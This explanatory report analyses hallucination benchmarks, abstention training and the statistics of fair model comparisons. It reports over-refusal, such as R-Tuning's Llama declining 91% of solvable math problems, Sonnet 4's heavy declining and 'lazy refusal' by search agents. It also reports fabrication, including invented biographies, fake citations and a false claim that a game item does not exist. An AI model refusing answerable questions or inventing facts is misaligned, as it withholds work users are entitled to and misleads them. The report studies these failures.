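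The tradeoff is much worse for Astra. Going from high to max effort adds almost no right answers and between 2 and 3 wrong ones per 100 questions, so high effort is better for this kind of question if wrong answers matter at all. On the older question set in Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, Astra's net score was also slightly better at high effort (44) than at the next setting up (43), though a one-point difference means little by itself.

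Astra's accuracy pattern looks more typical. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5's accuracy at 37.4% at low effort and 38.9% at medium, and GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 56% to 57% between its two top settings. Claude Fable 5.1 gains about one point on the current version. Carbon's nine-point gain is unusual. Its weights don't change with the setting, so they probably store many facts that the model fails to retrieve at medium effort or leaves out because it abstains too readily.

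### When thinking helps

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored. Jang and colleagues' small model could complete "The capital of X is" but couldn't give the same capital when asked for it as a list entry. A model that reasons first may be able to restate the question in a form it can answer. This may partly explain why reasoning raised accuracy by about two points on average in Li's tests of rare facts.

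*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) shows that thinking can also introduce errors. The paper tested Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with thinking on and off and sorted the questions by whether each mode got them right. In some cases the model answered correctly without thinking but reasoned its way to a wrong answer with it. When the model recalled a fact only weakly, thinking longer tended to make it confuse similar names or build on unsupported associations.

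Reasoning helps more when the model has something to check. On HalluHard, where models have to cite sources, Fan and colleagues found that GPT models hallucinated less when they reasoned more effectively. A model with a source in front of it can compare a claim with the text and correct a mismatch, which it can't do with a birthday it only partly remembers. However, some of the improvement could come from making fewer risky claims.

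### Why reasoning models do badly on summaries

Reasoning models mostly didn't do well on Vectara's summarization test when it launched in late 2025, even though a summary also comes with a source to check. Several "thinking models", including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, had hallucination rates above 10%, while the best model's rate was about 3%. Vectara didn't offer a cause.

One possible cause is that these models draw conclusions that Vectara's prompt forbids. If an article says that a company's sales fell after a factory fire, a reasoning model may write that the fire caused the fall. If this explanation is right, the same model should do worse with thinking on than off, mainly on articles that leave something to infer.

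*HalluWorld* (2026) allows a rough test because it ran two models at several settings and asked them about simulated worlds whose true state the testers knew.

| Model | Effort | All questions | Memory questions | Causal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 4.8% | 5.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 4.8% | 5.5% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 7.2% | 5.0% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 8.0% | 6.4% | 25.9% |
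| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Max | 8.1% | 5.9% | 27.1% |

As predicted, thinking raises Claude's hallucination rate by about seven points on causal questions and hardly at all on the rest. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit the prediction, since thinking makes almost no difference to its rate. Even for Claude, the overall rise is about one point, far too small to explain a gap between 3% and more than 10% on Vectara's test. Answering questions about a simulated world is also a different task from summarising an article.

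Summary length, the other possible cause, could matter more. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 5 claims has about a 5% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a summary with 12 claims has about an 11% chance. A model that writes fuller summaries could therefore have about twice the hallucination rate of another that is equally careful with each claim. Vectara reports average summary length next to the hallucination rate, so readers can take length into account.

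Reasoning training doesn't necessarily make a model hallucinate more in summaries. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, has a hallucination rate of about 4% when summarizing. Differences in how developers train their models to write probably explain more of the variation in rates than thinking itself does. Running one model on the same articles with thinking on and off, and limiting both sets of summaries to the same length, would settle much of this question.

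### Comparing families at unequal effort

Artificial Analysis' top scores for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon are at high effort, while those for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are at max. At medium effort, Carbon has a net score of 47, which would put it behind Opus instead of ahead. Its conditional rate would then match Argon's 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard, with at least as many correct answers as Argon.

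Using the same effort label for every model wouldn't make the comparison equal, because "max" is just the most effort each developer allows. Artificial Analysis found that, at max effort on its general Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 used about 78,000 output tokens per task, while Astra used 27,000.

Customers may not use the setting that was tested. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page leads with results at max reasoning effort, but the model defaults to medium. Answers begin after about 6 seconds at medium, compared with about 200 seconds at max. Few people would choose to wait that long for an answer to a factual question, and Astra gives more wrong answers at max than at high.

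Changing the reasoning effort shifted the conditional rate by about seven points for both Carbon and Astra. That is enough to reorder models with similar scores, but far smaller than the 90-point gap between Argon and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When two families are within about ten points of each other, a buyer should compare them at the settings they would use, or at equal cost, before attributing the difference to the models themselves.

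## Does training a model to say "I don't know" make it more reliable?

Abstention training usually makes a model answer fewer questions, and the better methods also make its remaining answers more reliable. One comparison trained the same Llama model in two ways, after which both versions answered about half of the questions. One version got 37% of its answers right, no better than before training, while the other got 60% right. Hallucination rates don't capture this difference well, because they can fall a long way even if a model declines questions at random.

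### Learning to decline from examples

An "I don't know" in the training data helps only if the model lacks the answer, so developers first have to find out what the model knows. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in its training set once. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, they replaced the answers to the questions it had got wrong with an expression of uncertainty.

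One attempt is a noisy test of knowledge, since a model can get lucky. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, sampled 256 answers to each question and changed the label to "I don't know" only if all of them were wrong. (This is Zhepei Wei, not the Jason Wei who led the SimpleQA paper.)

Microsoft used a similar method for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the model almost never admitted ignorance without this training. If a user asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, it would invent a plausible name. Microsoft ran phi-4 several times on trivia questions to estimate how often it was right. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer to each question, a refusal, and an altered question that nobody could be expected to answer. For "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?", the altered question might ask about an Edgar Greenwood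 instead, or how many times Earhart crossed the English Channel.

phi-4 trained on the correct answer where it was usually right, and on the refusal where it was usually wrong or the question was an altered one. Preference optimisation followed. It favoured correct answers over refusals on questions that phi-4 sometimes got right, and refusals over wrong answers on questions that it sometimes got wrong.

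Labels like these can conflict. Suppose a model represents two small colleges in nearly the same way but has stored the founding year of only one. The labels then train it to give the year for one college and decline to answer for the other. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies this as a cause of over-refusal, in which a trained model declines questions it could have answered. The labels also go out of date because they stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

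### Learning to decline from rewards

Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This removes the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in most benchmarks. Training favours responses that score above the average for their question, so "I don't know" becomes more likely when the model's other responses are all wrong and less likely when most are right. The training signal therefore depends on which questions the model can answer at that point in training.

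When training instead gave a reward of −1 to every response except a correct answer, declining scored the same as a wrong guess, and the model soon stopped declining almost entirely.

The effect depends heavily on the size of the penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with different penalties. Under the harshest, answering was worthwhile only if the model was right at least 90% of the time. During training, its accuracy on the problems it attempted peaked at about 80% before it all but stopped answering. After training, it declined at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had previously solved in eight out of eight attempts. With a penalty one-sixteenth as large, it declined only 1–3%. Neither version learned to tell hard problems from easy ones.

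Search agents have an extra incentive to decline, because declining takes much less work than several rounds of searching. *To Answer or to Abstain* calls this "lazy refusal" and addresses it by setting the reward for declining separately for each question. The reward is small if the agent would probably have found the answer, and it shrinks further if the agent starts declining too often.

### Silence and self-knowledge

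Suppose a model has to answer 1,000 questions and gets 400 right and 600 wrong. Now suppose two versions of it each decline 500 of them. One picks them at random, and the other mostly picks questions it would have got wrong.

| | Answers everything | Declines at random | Declines well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 200 | 360 |
| Wrong | 600 | 300 | 140 |
| Declined | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 100% | 37.5% | 22% |
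| Accuracy on attempted questions | 40% | 40% | 72% |
| Net score | −20 | −10 | 22 |

Declining questions at random cuts the conditional rate from 100% to 37.5% and even improves the net score, although the model is no better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly and its answers are exactly as unreliable as before. Only accuracy on attempted questions shows this lack of improvement, and a model can raise that accuracy by answering very few questions.

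Plotting the share of a model's answers that are wrong against the share of questions it answers solves the problem. To draw this curve, an evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident and measures the error rate on the top tenth, then the top fifth, and so on. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard names for the two quantities, selective risk for the error rate and coverage for the share of questions answered.

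The model that declines at random has a flat curve, with 60% of its answers wrong however many questions it answers. If the model perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, it would make no errors until it had answered 40% of the questions, and 20% of its answers would be wrong when it had answered 50%. The version that declines well gets 28% wrong at that point, which is quite close to the limit.

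Training that only makes a model more cautious moves it along its curve of error rate against share of questions answered, so it makes fewer errors by answering fewer questions. Training that improves the model's self-knowledge lowers the curve, so it makes fewer errors while answering the same share. Benchmarks usually publish one point per model. That is enough to compare two models fairly if they answer about the same share of questions, or if one answers more and is also right more often when it answers.

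### What the training methods achieve

The table uses results from Wei and colleagues that allow this comparison. It shows averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B without search. The share answered, the conditional rate and the accuracy on attempted questions are calculated from their published accuracy and error share. Their version of R-Tuning replaces the answer with "I don't know".

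| Training | Share answered | Accuracy | Error share | Conditional hallucination rate | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 85% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 78% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 100% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 100% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 53% | 19.9% | 33.5% | 42% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 52% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 30% | 60% |

R-Tuning nearly halved the conditional rate, but the answers the model still gave were no more likely to be correct than before. TruthRL answered almost the same share of questions as R-Tuning, was right far more often, and kept nearly all of the original model's correct answers.

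R-Tuning did teach the model some selectivity about which questions to decline. Fine-tuning on answers alone lowered accuracy to 24.8%, so this kind of training evidently damaged recall. Compared with that version, R-Tuning kept about four-fifths of the right answers while declining nearly half of the questions, which is much better than declining at random and roughly made up for the damage.

R-Tuning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on attempted questions from 27% to 46%, but the model answered only 21% of the questions. With TruthRL, the model answered about 32% of the questions and got 59% of those right.

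The original R-Tuning results were also mixed. Zhang and colleagues scored their models by average precision, which summarises a curve much like the one above. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, R-Tuning scored less than half a point higher than ordinary fine-tuning when the questions covered subjects used in training. On other subjects, it scored 13 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning for their largest model but 3.5 points lower for the next largest.

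Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, which moves a model along its curve. The Llama model in this test was given search results. The second column shows the confidence below which declining earns more on average than answering.

| Reward for declining | Should decline below | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
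| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removes 7.5 wrong answers and about one right answer per 100 questions, which is a good tradeoff. Raising it again removes 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good.

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and train a second component to check its answers. Terven and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to predict whether each of the original model's answers was correct, and showed an answer only if the predicted chance was high enough. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, this raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 264 right answers instead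 of 156, with about 45 wrong answers in either case.

The gain didn't fully carry over to NQ-Open, a different set of questions. The checker still beat the filter there, but a system that declined everything would have scored higher. Terven and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the answering model and found no consistent benefit. Each run used only 504 questions, so this result is weak evidence against methods like TruthRL.

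### How a model might tell what it knows

In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic traced part of this decision inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) that are active by default and lead the model to say it can't answer. When the model recognises a well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress the default ones and the model answers. With an unfamiliar name, the default features stay active. When the researchers activated the features for a known name in a prompt about an unfamiliar person, the model made things up about that person.

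This signal is useful, but it tracks whether a name is familiar, not whether the model has stored the fact being asked for. A model can recognise the name of a famous bridge without having stored the year it opened, and recognising the name would then suppress the caution it needs. This could help explain why models so often get dates wrong for prominent subjects.

Microsoft's altered questions cover both cases. The question about Edgar Greenwood trains phi-4 to decline when a name is unfamiliar, and the question about Earhart and the Channel keeps the famous name but changes the fact.

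### The most cautious models

Some of the models with the lowest hallucination rates answer very few questions. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis reports a conditional rate of 13.9% for Cohere's Command A+, the third lowest, but an accuracy of 9.8%. Its error share is therefore 0.902 × 0.139 = 12.5%, so it gives more wrong answers than right ones. The table compares it with models from earlier sections. The last two columns are calculated and ignore partial answers.

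| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Share answered | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | 9.8% | 13.9% | 22% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025, older questions) | 16% | 26% | 38% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39.6% | 79.3% | 88% | 45% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 48.9% | 4.2% | 51% | 96% |

Command A+ and GPT-6 Luna have conditional rates at opposite ends of the range, but their answers are about equally likely to be right. Luna gives four times as many answers. Carbon answers about half of the questions and is almost always right when it does, as expected of a model that has learned many facts and can recognize which questions it would get wrong.

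Command A+ may still be good at judging its own knowledge. Its 44% accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer is impressive if it would get only 12% right when forced to answer everything. If it would still get 44% right, it is declining at random. Its published scores fit either case, and a second run in which the model had to answer every question would show which is correct.

MiniCPM5-1B is the most extreme case, with a 1% rate on the older question set in Jackson and colleagues' benchmark. A program that always printed "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%, so we can infer almost nothing about the model's usefulness from this figure alone. Command A+ and Haiku are better candidates for work where a search engine handles the questions they decline, provided that someone also checks the answers they give.

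phi-4 has the opposite problem, because abstention training lowered its score on SimpleQA. Microsoft reports that the model attempted fewer and fewer of the questions during post-training, and that its final F-score was below the base model's. To explain why, the *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives a hypothetical model that always guesses and gets 6% right. After abstention training it gets 3% right and 3% wrong, and declines 94%. Its F-score falls slightly, from 6% to about 5.7%. But its conditional rate drops from 100% to 3%, and half of its answers are now right instead of one in 17.

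Microsoft therefore considers phi-4's behaviour better than Qwen 2.5 14B's, even though Qwen scores higher on SimpleQA. That judgement is reasonable because a small model can answer so few of these questions correctly that most of its guesses would mislead people.

### What caution costs

Claude Sonnet 4 lost much more accuracy. It answered 51.1% of questions correctly across Li's seven tiers of increasingly rare facts, 21.5 points below the 72.6% of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the fifth tier, it declined 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model.

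Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6% of the questions correctly, so it got at most 27.4% wrong. Even if Sonnet 4 had made no mistakes, it would have given at most 27 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, while giving about 21 fewer right ones. The actual reduction in wrong answers must be smaller, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also declined some questions. For someone who considers a wrong answer as bad as a missing right one, Sonnet 4 was probably worse on this test. It would be a better choice for someone who considers a wrong answer several times as bad.

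Li thinks Sonnet 4 probably still holds most of the facts it declined to state, but says nobody can measure this directly. The best evidence comes from running the same weights with different settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points lower when it reasoned before answering, and Li attributes such drops largely to more frequent refusals. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.1's score by 14.6 points. Changing a setting doesn't add or remove stored facts, so both models must hold many facts that they state under only one setting.

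But Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are different models, and the newer one may have learned from different data or lost some facts during training. One could test this by telling Sonnet 4 to give its best guess every time. A score close to 72.6% would mean that Sonnet 4 still had the knowledge and that users could recover much of it with a prompt. If the score stayed low, the cause would be less clear, because the model might keep declining to answer or guess badly at facts it could recall in other ways.

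### From short questions to other tasks

Training a model to decline some factual questions can also make it decline other kinds of questions that it could previously answer. After R-Tuning on factual questions, Wei and colleagues' Llama model declined 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83% of them. Some of these refusals may have been justified, since the version fine-tuned only on answers solved just 16.3%. The version trained with TruthRL avoided the problem, declining 2.7% and solving 84.6%.

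*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that when models learn to abstain through instruction tuning, the behavior transfers poorly between subjects and further fine-tuning can weaken it. Kirichenko and colleagues' tests of reasoning models, described in the previous section, are an example of this weakening.

There is much less evidence on long answers. One discouraging example is phi-4, which even after abstention training sometimes invents a biography when a user asks "Who is X?" with a plausible name. One possible reason is that its preference training used only the first five tokens of each response. That teaches a model how to begin a refusal, but the doubtful date in a biography may come in the third paragraph, long after the model has begun to answer.

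In a long answer, the model should leave out or flag its weakest claims rather than decline to answer, and training on short questions gives it no practice at this. If a response contains 20 independent claims and the model is 95% sure of each, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36%. A model that declined whenever it was less than half sure of the whole response would throw away about 19 true claims to avoid one false one.

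Extra rounds of search can also make models less likely to admit that they lack an answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on items added to the video game *Minecraft* after the models' training and after the date of the documents they could search. One round of search made models more likely to admit that they lacked the answer in 38 of 40 set-ups. But when the models could ask for up to two more rounds, they admitted it less often in 30 of the 40, and their accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The extra passages were often about related items, which may have made the models overconfident. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model admitted that it lacked the answer.

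Some responses that look cautious are false. When Thakur and colleagues asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the game had no such item, so it would give 0 points. The item exists and gives 4 points. The response reflected a gap in the model's information but presented it as a fact about the game.

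## How many questions and topics does a fair comparison need?

A tester needs about 1,570 independent questions per model to distinguish two models whose scores differ by five points, or roughly half that if both models answer the same questions. The questions also have to cover many topics. Most small comparisons of vendors have far too few questions and topics. They can still reveal a very large gap, but only for the kind of question they include.

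### Counting questions

If a model would answer a share p of all questions of some kind correctly, its score on n independent questions of that kind has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about ±10 points for a model that scores 50% on 100 questions.

Comparing two models takes more questions because both scores are uncertain. Each model needs about

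n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / gap²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the models are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For a five-point gap between rates near 50%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

| Gap between the models | Questions for each model, different questions | Same questions for both, correlation 0.5 |
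|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 | about 50 |
| 10 points | about 390 | about 200 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 | about 785 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 | about 4,900 |

The last column shows the benefit of pairing, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends whenever two models have answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and an unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores together. Looking at the difference on each question removes this shared luck:

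variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

When two models answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference in scores is half what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the comparison needs half as many questions. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. In a paired test with 785 questions and a five-point gap, one model alone would be right on about 118 questions and the other alone on about 79. Both would be right or both wrong on the remaining 588 or so.

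Pairing requires the result for each question, so a reader who has only two published percentages can't do it.

### Conditional rates rest on fewer questions

If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, its conditional hallucination rate is calculated from the other 30, so a rate of 50% has a margin of error of ±18 percentage points. The error share on the same test would be 15%, with a margin of ±7 points.

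This problem gets worse as models improve, because the conditional rate is based only on the questions a model misses. Claude Fable 5.1 missed about 950 of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1, so its conditional rate of 70% has a margin of about ±3 points. If the 42 topics are equal in size, each has about 71 questions, of which Fable missed about 23 on average. With that many misses, its rate for a single topic has a margin of about ±19 points.

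Detecting a five-point gap between two conditional rates near 50% requires about 1,570 missed questions per model. If both models miss 40% of the questions, the test needs about 3,900 questions, more than AA-Omniscience v1.1 has. Pairing helps less here because the two models miss different questions. A dozen missed questions per model would be enough to show a gap as large as the 90-point one between Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

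### Questions on the same topic overlap

These formulas assume that questions are independent. Forty questions about tax law are not, because a model that has learned a lot of tax law will do well on most of them. Statisticians measure the cost with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per topic, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between topics. If ρ is 0, a model's result on one tax question predicts its result on another no better than a result from a different topic would. If ρ is 1, every question on a topic has the same result, so one question per topic would be enough. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions.

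With 200 questions in five topics and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 200 questions give about as much precision as 41 independent ones. The table shows how the margin changes for a model that scores 50%.

| Questions | Topics | Design effect | Worth in independent questions | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 | ±7 |
| 200 | 40 | 1.4 | 143 | ±8 |
| 200 | 5 | 4.9 | 41 | ±15 |
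| 2,000 | 5 | 40.9 | 49 | ±14 |

Asking ten times as many questions on the same five topics barely helps. However many questions the tester adds, the full set never provides more information than 50 independent questions, which is the number of topics divided by ρ.

Suppose two vendors' models are equally accurate on everything except law, where one is 20 points better. On a test of five equally weighted topics that include law, that model leads by 4 points. Adding more questions on the same five topics would measure this lead more precisely, and the tester might then conclude with great confidence that the model knows more in general. On a test of 42 equally weighted topics, its lead would be only about half a point.

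Pairing doesn't solve this either. It removes the effect of question difficulty that both models share, but not the effect of a vendor's strength in one topic, because that strength is a difference between the models.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on real tests, including GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many versions with different names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time because its formula did not account for the repetition.

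The value of ρ varies a lot. It was about 0.74 for those templates but about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Even with that low ρ, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 random ones. Neither is a hallucination test, so these values indicate how widely ρ can range, but not how large it is for factual questions.

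A tester can't estimate ρ from a single topic, since one topic doesn't show how much topics differ. Qiu proposes borrowing the estimate from earlier results. On SWE-bench, the published results of ten systems predicted the extra uncertainty for the typical other system to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Individual systems varied more, and with 20 tasks from each of two projects, the prediction was off by roughly 8% or more for about half of them.

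### One biography

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) compares models on only one topic, using a single prompt. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist, gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the answers himself. The abstract reports 29 models, but the full results list 33. Thirteen models made no errors, Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

The answer key is excellent, because few people could check a claim about Monperrus's doctoral supervisor as reliably as Monperrus. The test is good evidence that particular models invented details about a little-known person, such as a false birth date or awards Monperrus never won. It also shows that a model can write about such a person without errors.

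A test on one biography can't rank vendors. With ρ = 0.1, one topic is worth at most ten independent questions, however many facts the biography contains. One vendor's training data may have included Monperrus's home page more often. The results are also error counts, not rates, even though the longest response was eight times as long as the shortest. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest and made the most.

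The abstract says the "gpt-5 family" did not hallucinate at all, but GPT-5.1 made two errors. Even on this one prompt, a result for some of a vendor's models didn't hold for its next model.

### A league table of 37 models

HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* ranked 37 models by how well they avoid hallucination, but gave no error bars. The top three were GPT-5 with thinking (86 points), GPT-5 in automatic mode (84) and Claude 4 Opus with thinking (83).

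The final score is the average of a factual score and a faithfulness score. The full report in Chinese, *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, by 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, doesn't give the number of questions, but it grades each faithfulness question as right or wrong. All 37 faithfulness scores are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 questions. If there were 25, a score of 80 would have a margin of about ±16 points.

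Claude had the higher factual score, 73 to 72. GPT-5 came out ahead because it scored 100 for faithfulness and Claude scored 92, a difference of two questions out of 25. Some of those questions were only loosely about hallucination. One required the model to write a short piece using the word "tree" exactly three times.

The gap between the top and bottom of the table, 86 against 41, is probably too large to be due to chance. The ranking is therefore decent evidence for rough tiers on these tasks, but weak evidence about which of the top four models is best.

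### Small medical comparisons

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) is a better-analysed small study. Seifi and Seyfi asked three models for ten references from memory on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. Two experts then looked up each reference without knowing which model had written it. DeepSeek-V3 made an error of some kind in 23% of its references, GPT-5.3 in 69% and Grok-4 in 73%.

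Grok's error rate varied widely by topic. All ten of its references on dangerous pressure inside the skull were accurate, while GPT got nine of its ten wrong. On two other topics, all of Grok's references had errors. The published rates give a ρ of about 0.38 for Grok, so its 100 references provide about as much information as 23 independent ones.

Grok entirely fabricated 50% of its references, and GPT entirely fabricated 27%. If the references were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. When Seifi and Seyfi allowed for the clustering, the gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.069), but DeepSeek's lead over both models remained significant.

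Each model had only one session per topic, so a poor result could reflect either a bad session or a topic the model handles badly. Repeating each request several times would distinguish the two.

The study supports the claim that DeepSeek-V3 invented fewer references than the other two in this specialty, but not the general claim that DeepSeek hallucinates less. Three other medical comparisons are limited in the same way because each covers a single topic. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* covers advice on heart failure, and *Performance of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3 in Patient-Facing Information* covers chest wall deformities. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, Jiang, Sun and Chen (2026) asked five models 24 questions.

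| Subject | Answers per model | DeepSeek's rate | Best rate among the others | DeepSeek's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurocritical care references | 100 | 23% | 69% (GPT-5.3) | First of 3 |
| Heart failure | 108 | 6% | 7% (ChatGPT) | First of 4 |
| Chest wall deformities | 80 | 11% | 5% (ChatGPT-4o) | Last of 3 |
| Acute pancreatitis | 24 | 38% | 0% (GPT-5.4) | Last of 5 |

DeepSeek came first twice and last twice. The studies used different model versions, prompts and definitions of a hallucination, and the heart failure and chest wall gaps between DeepSeek and ChatGPT are small enough to be due to chance. But someone who read only one of these studies could have concluded that DeepSeek was the best or the worst model, depending on which one they read.

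A large test can still be narrow. *NitiBench+* (2026) checked whether the sections of Thai law that 33 models cited from memory exist. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. This is strong evidence that it rarely invents sections of Thai law, although a real section can still be the wrong one for the case. The same model answers about 22% of AA-Omniscience questions wrongly.

### What 42 topics add

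A fair comparison needs breadth because the leading model can change with the topic. AA-Omniscience was designed to cover a broad range of topics, and Jackson and colleagues reported its first results in 2025. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

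Weaker models had specialities as well. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

Some of these first places may be due to luck. If the 6,000 questions were split equally, each domain had about 1,000, and Opus's net score in one domain would have a margin of about ±5 points. Smaller tests have wider margins per domain. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) has 827 Arabic questions in 13 domains, or about 64 per domain, which gives a margin of about ±12 points for a rate of 50%.

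The overall scores in the current version are more reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 54 to 48, and the margin on that difference is about ±3.5 points even without pairing. The two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is well within the margin. Clustering would widen these margins. If just 2% of the variation were between topics, the ±3.5-point margin would grow to about ±5.4, only just below Carbon's six-point lead.

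Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between public and private scores across 86 models, which is good evidence that the test has enough questions to measure a model's performance on the 42 topics it covers. It is weaker evidence about the order of models with similar scores. If the 86 scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a model's public and private scores could still typically differ by about 3 points.

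The correlation also doesn't show that the ranking would hold on other topics, because both sets cover the same ones. In the first version, Jackson and colleagues chose the 600 public questions so that models' results would match those on the full set, which makes close agreement less surprising. They warn against using the public set, which had only about 14 questions per topic, to compare models within a domain.

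### Why repeating the test doesn't help

Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each and found that the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005. They therefore score each model on a single run. (The 0.005 is probably on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes it half a point on the published scale. One changed answer moves the published score by about 0.017 points or more, so a deviation of 0.005 points would mean that answers almost never changed.)

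That is a sound reason not to pay for ten runs, but it says nothing about whether the topics were well chosen. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variation between questions + randomness in the answers) / n

Repeating a test shows only the randomness in the answers. The questions and topics stay the same, so a vendor with an advantage in those topics has it in every run. The average can be very steady without showing how vendors compare on other topics.

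Asking each question several times does help when a model's answers vary between runs and there are few questions. In one of Miller's examples, a paired test with 198 questions can detect a gap of 13.2 points if each model answers every question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Unlimited repeats would lower that only to about 6.6 points.

### Error bars

Miller advises testers to publish each score with its standard error, the number of questions, and the number of clusters (groups of related questions). The standard error should account for any clustering. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this adjustment tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34.

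Many testers evidently underestimate their margins of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true margins are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using Miller's basic formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, because it then gives a margin of error of zero.

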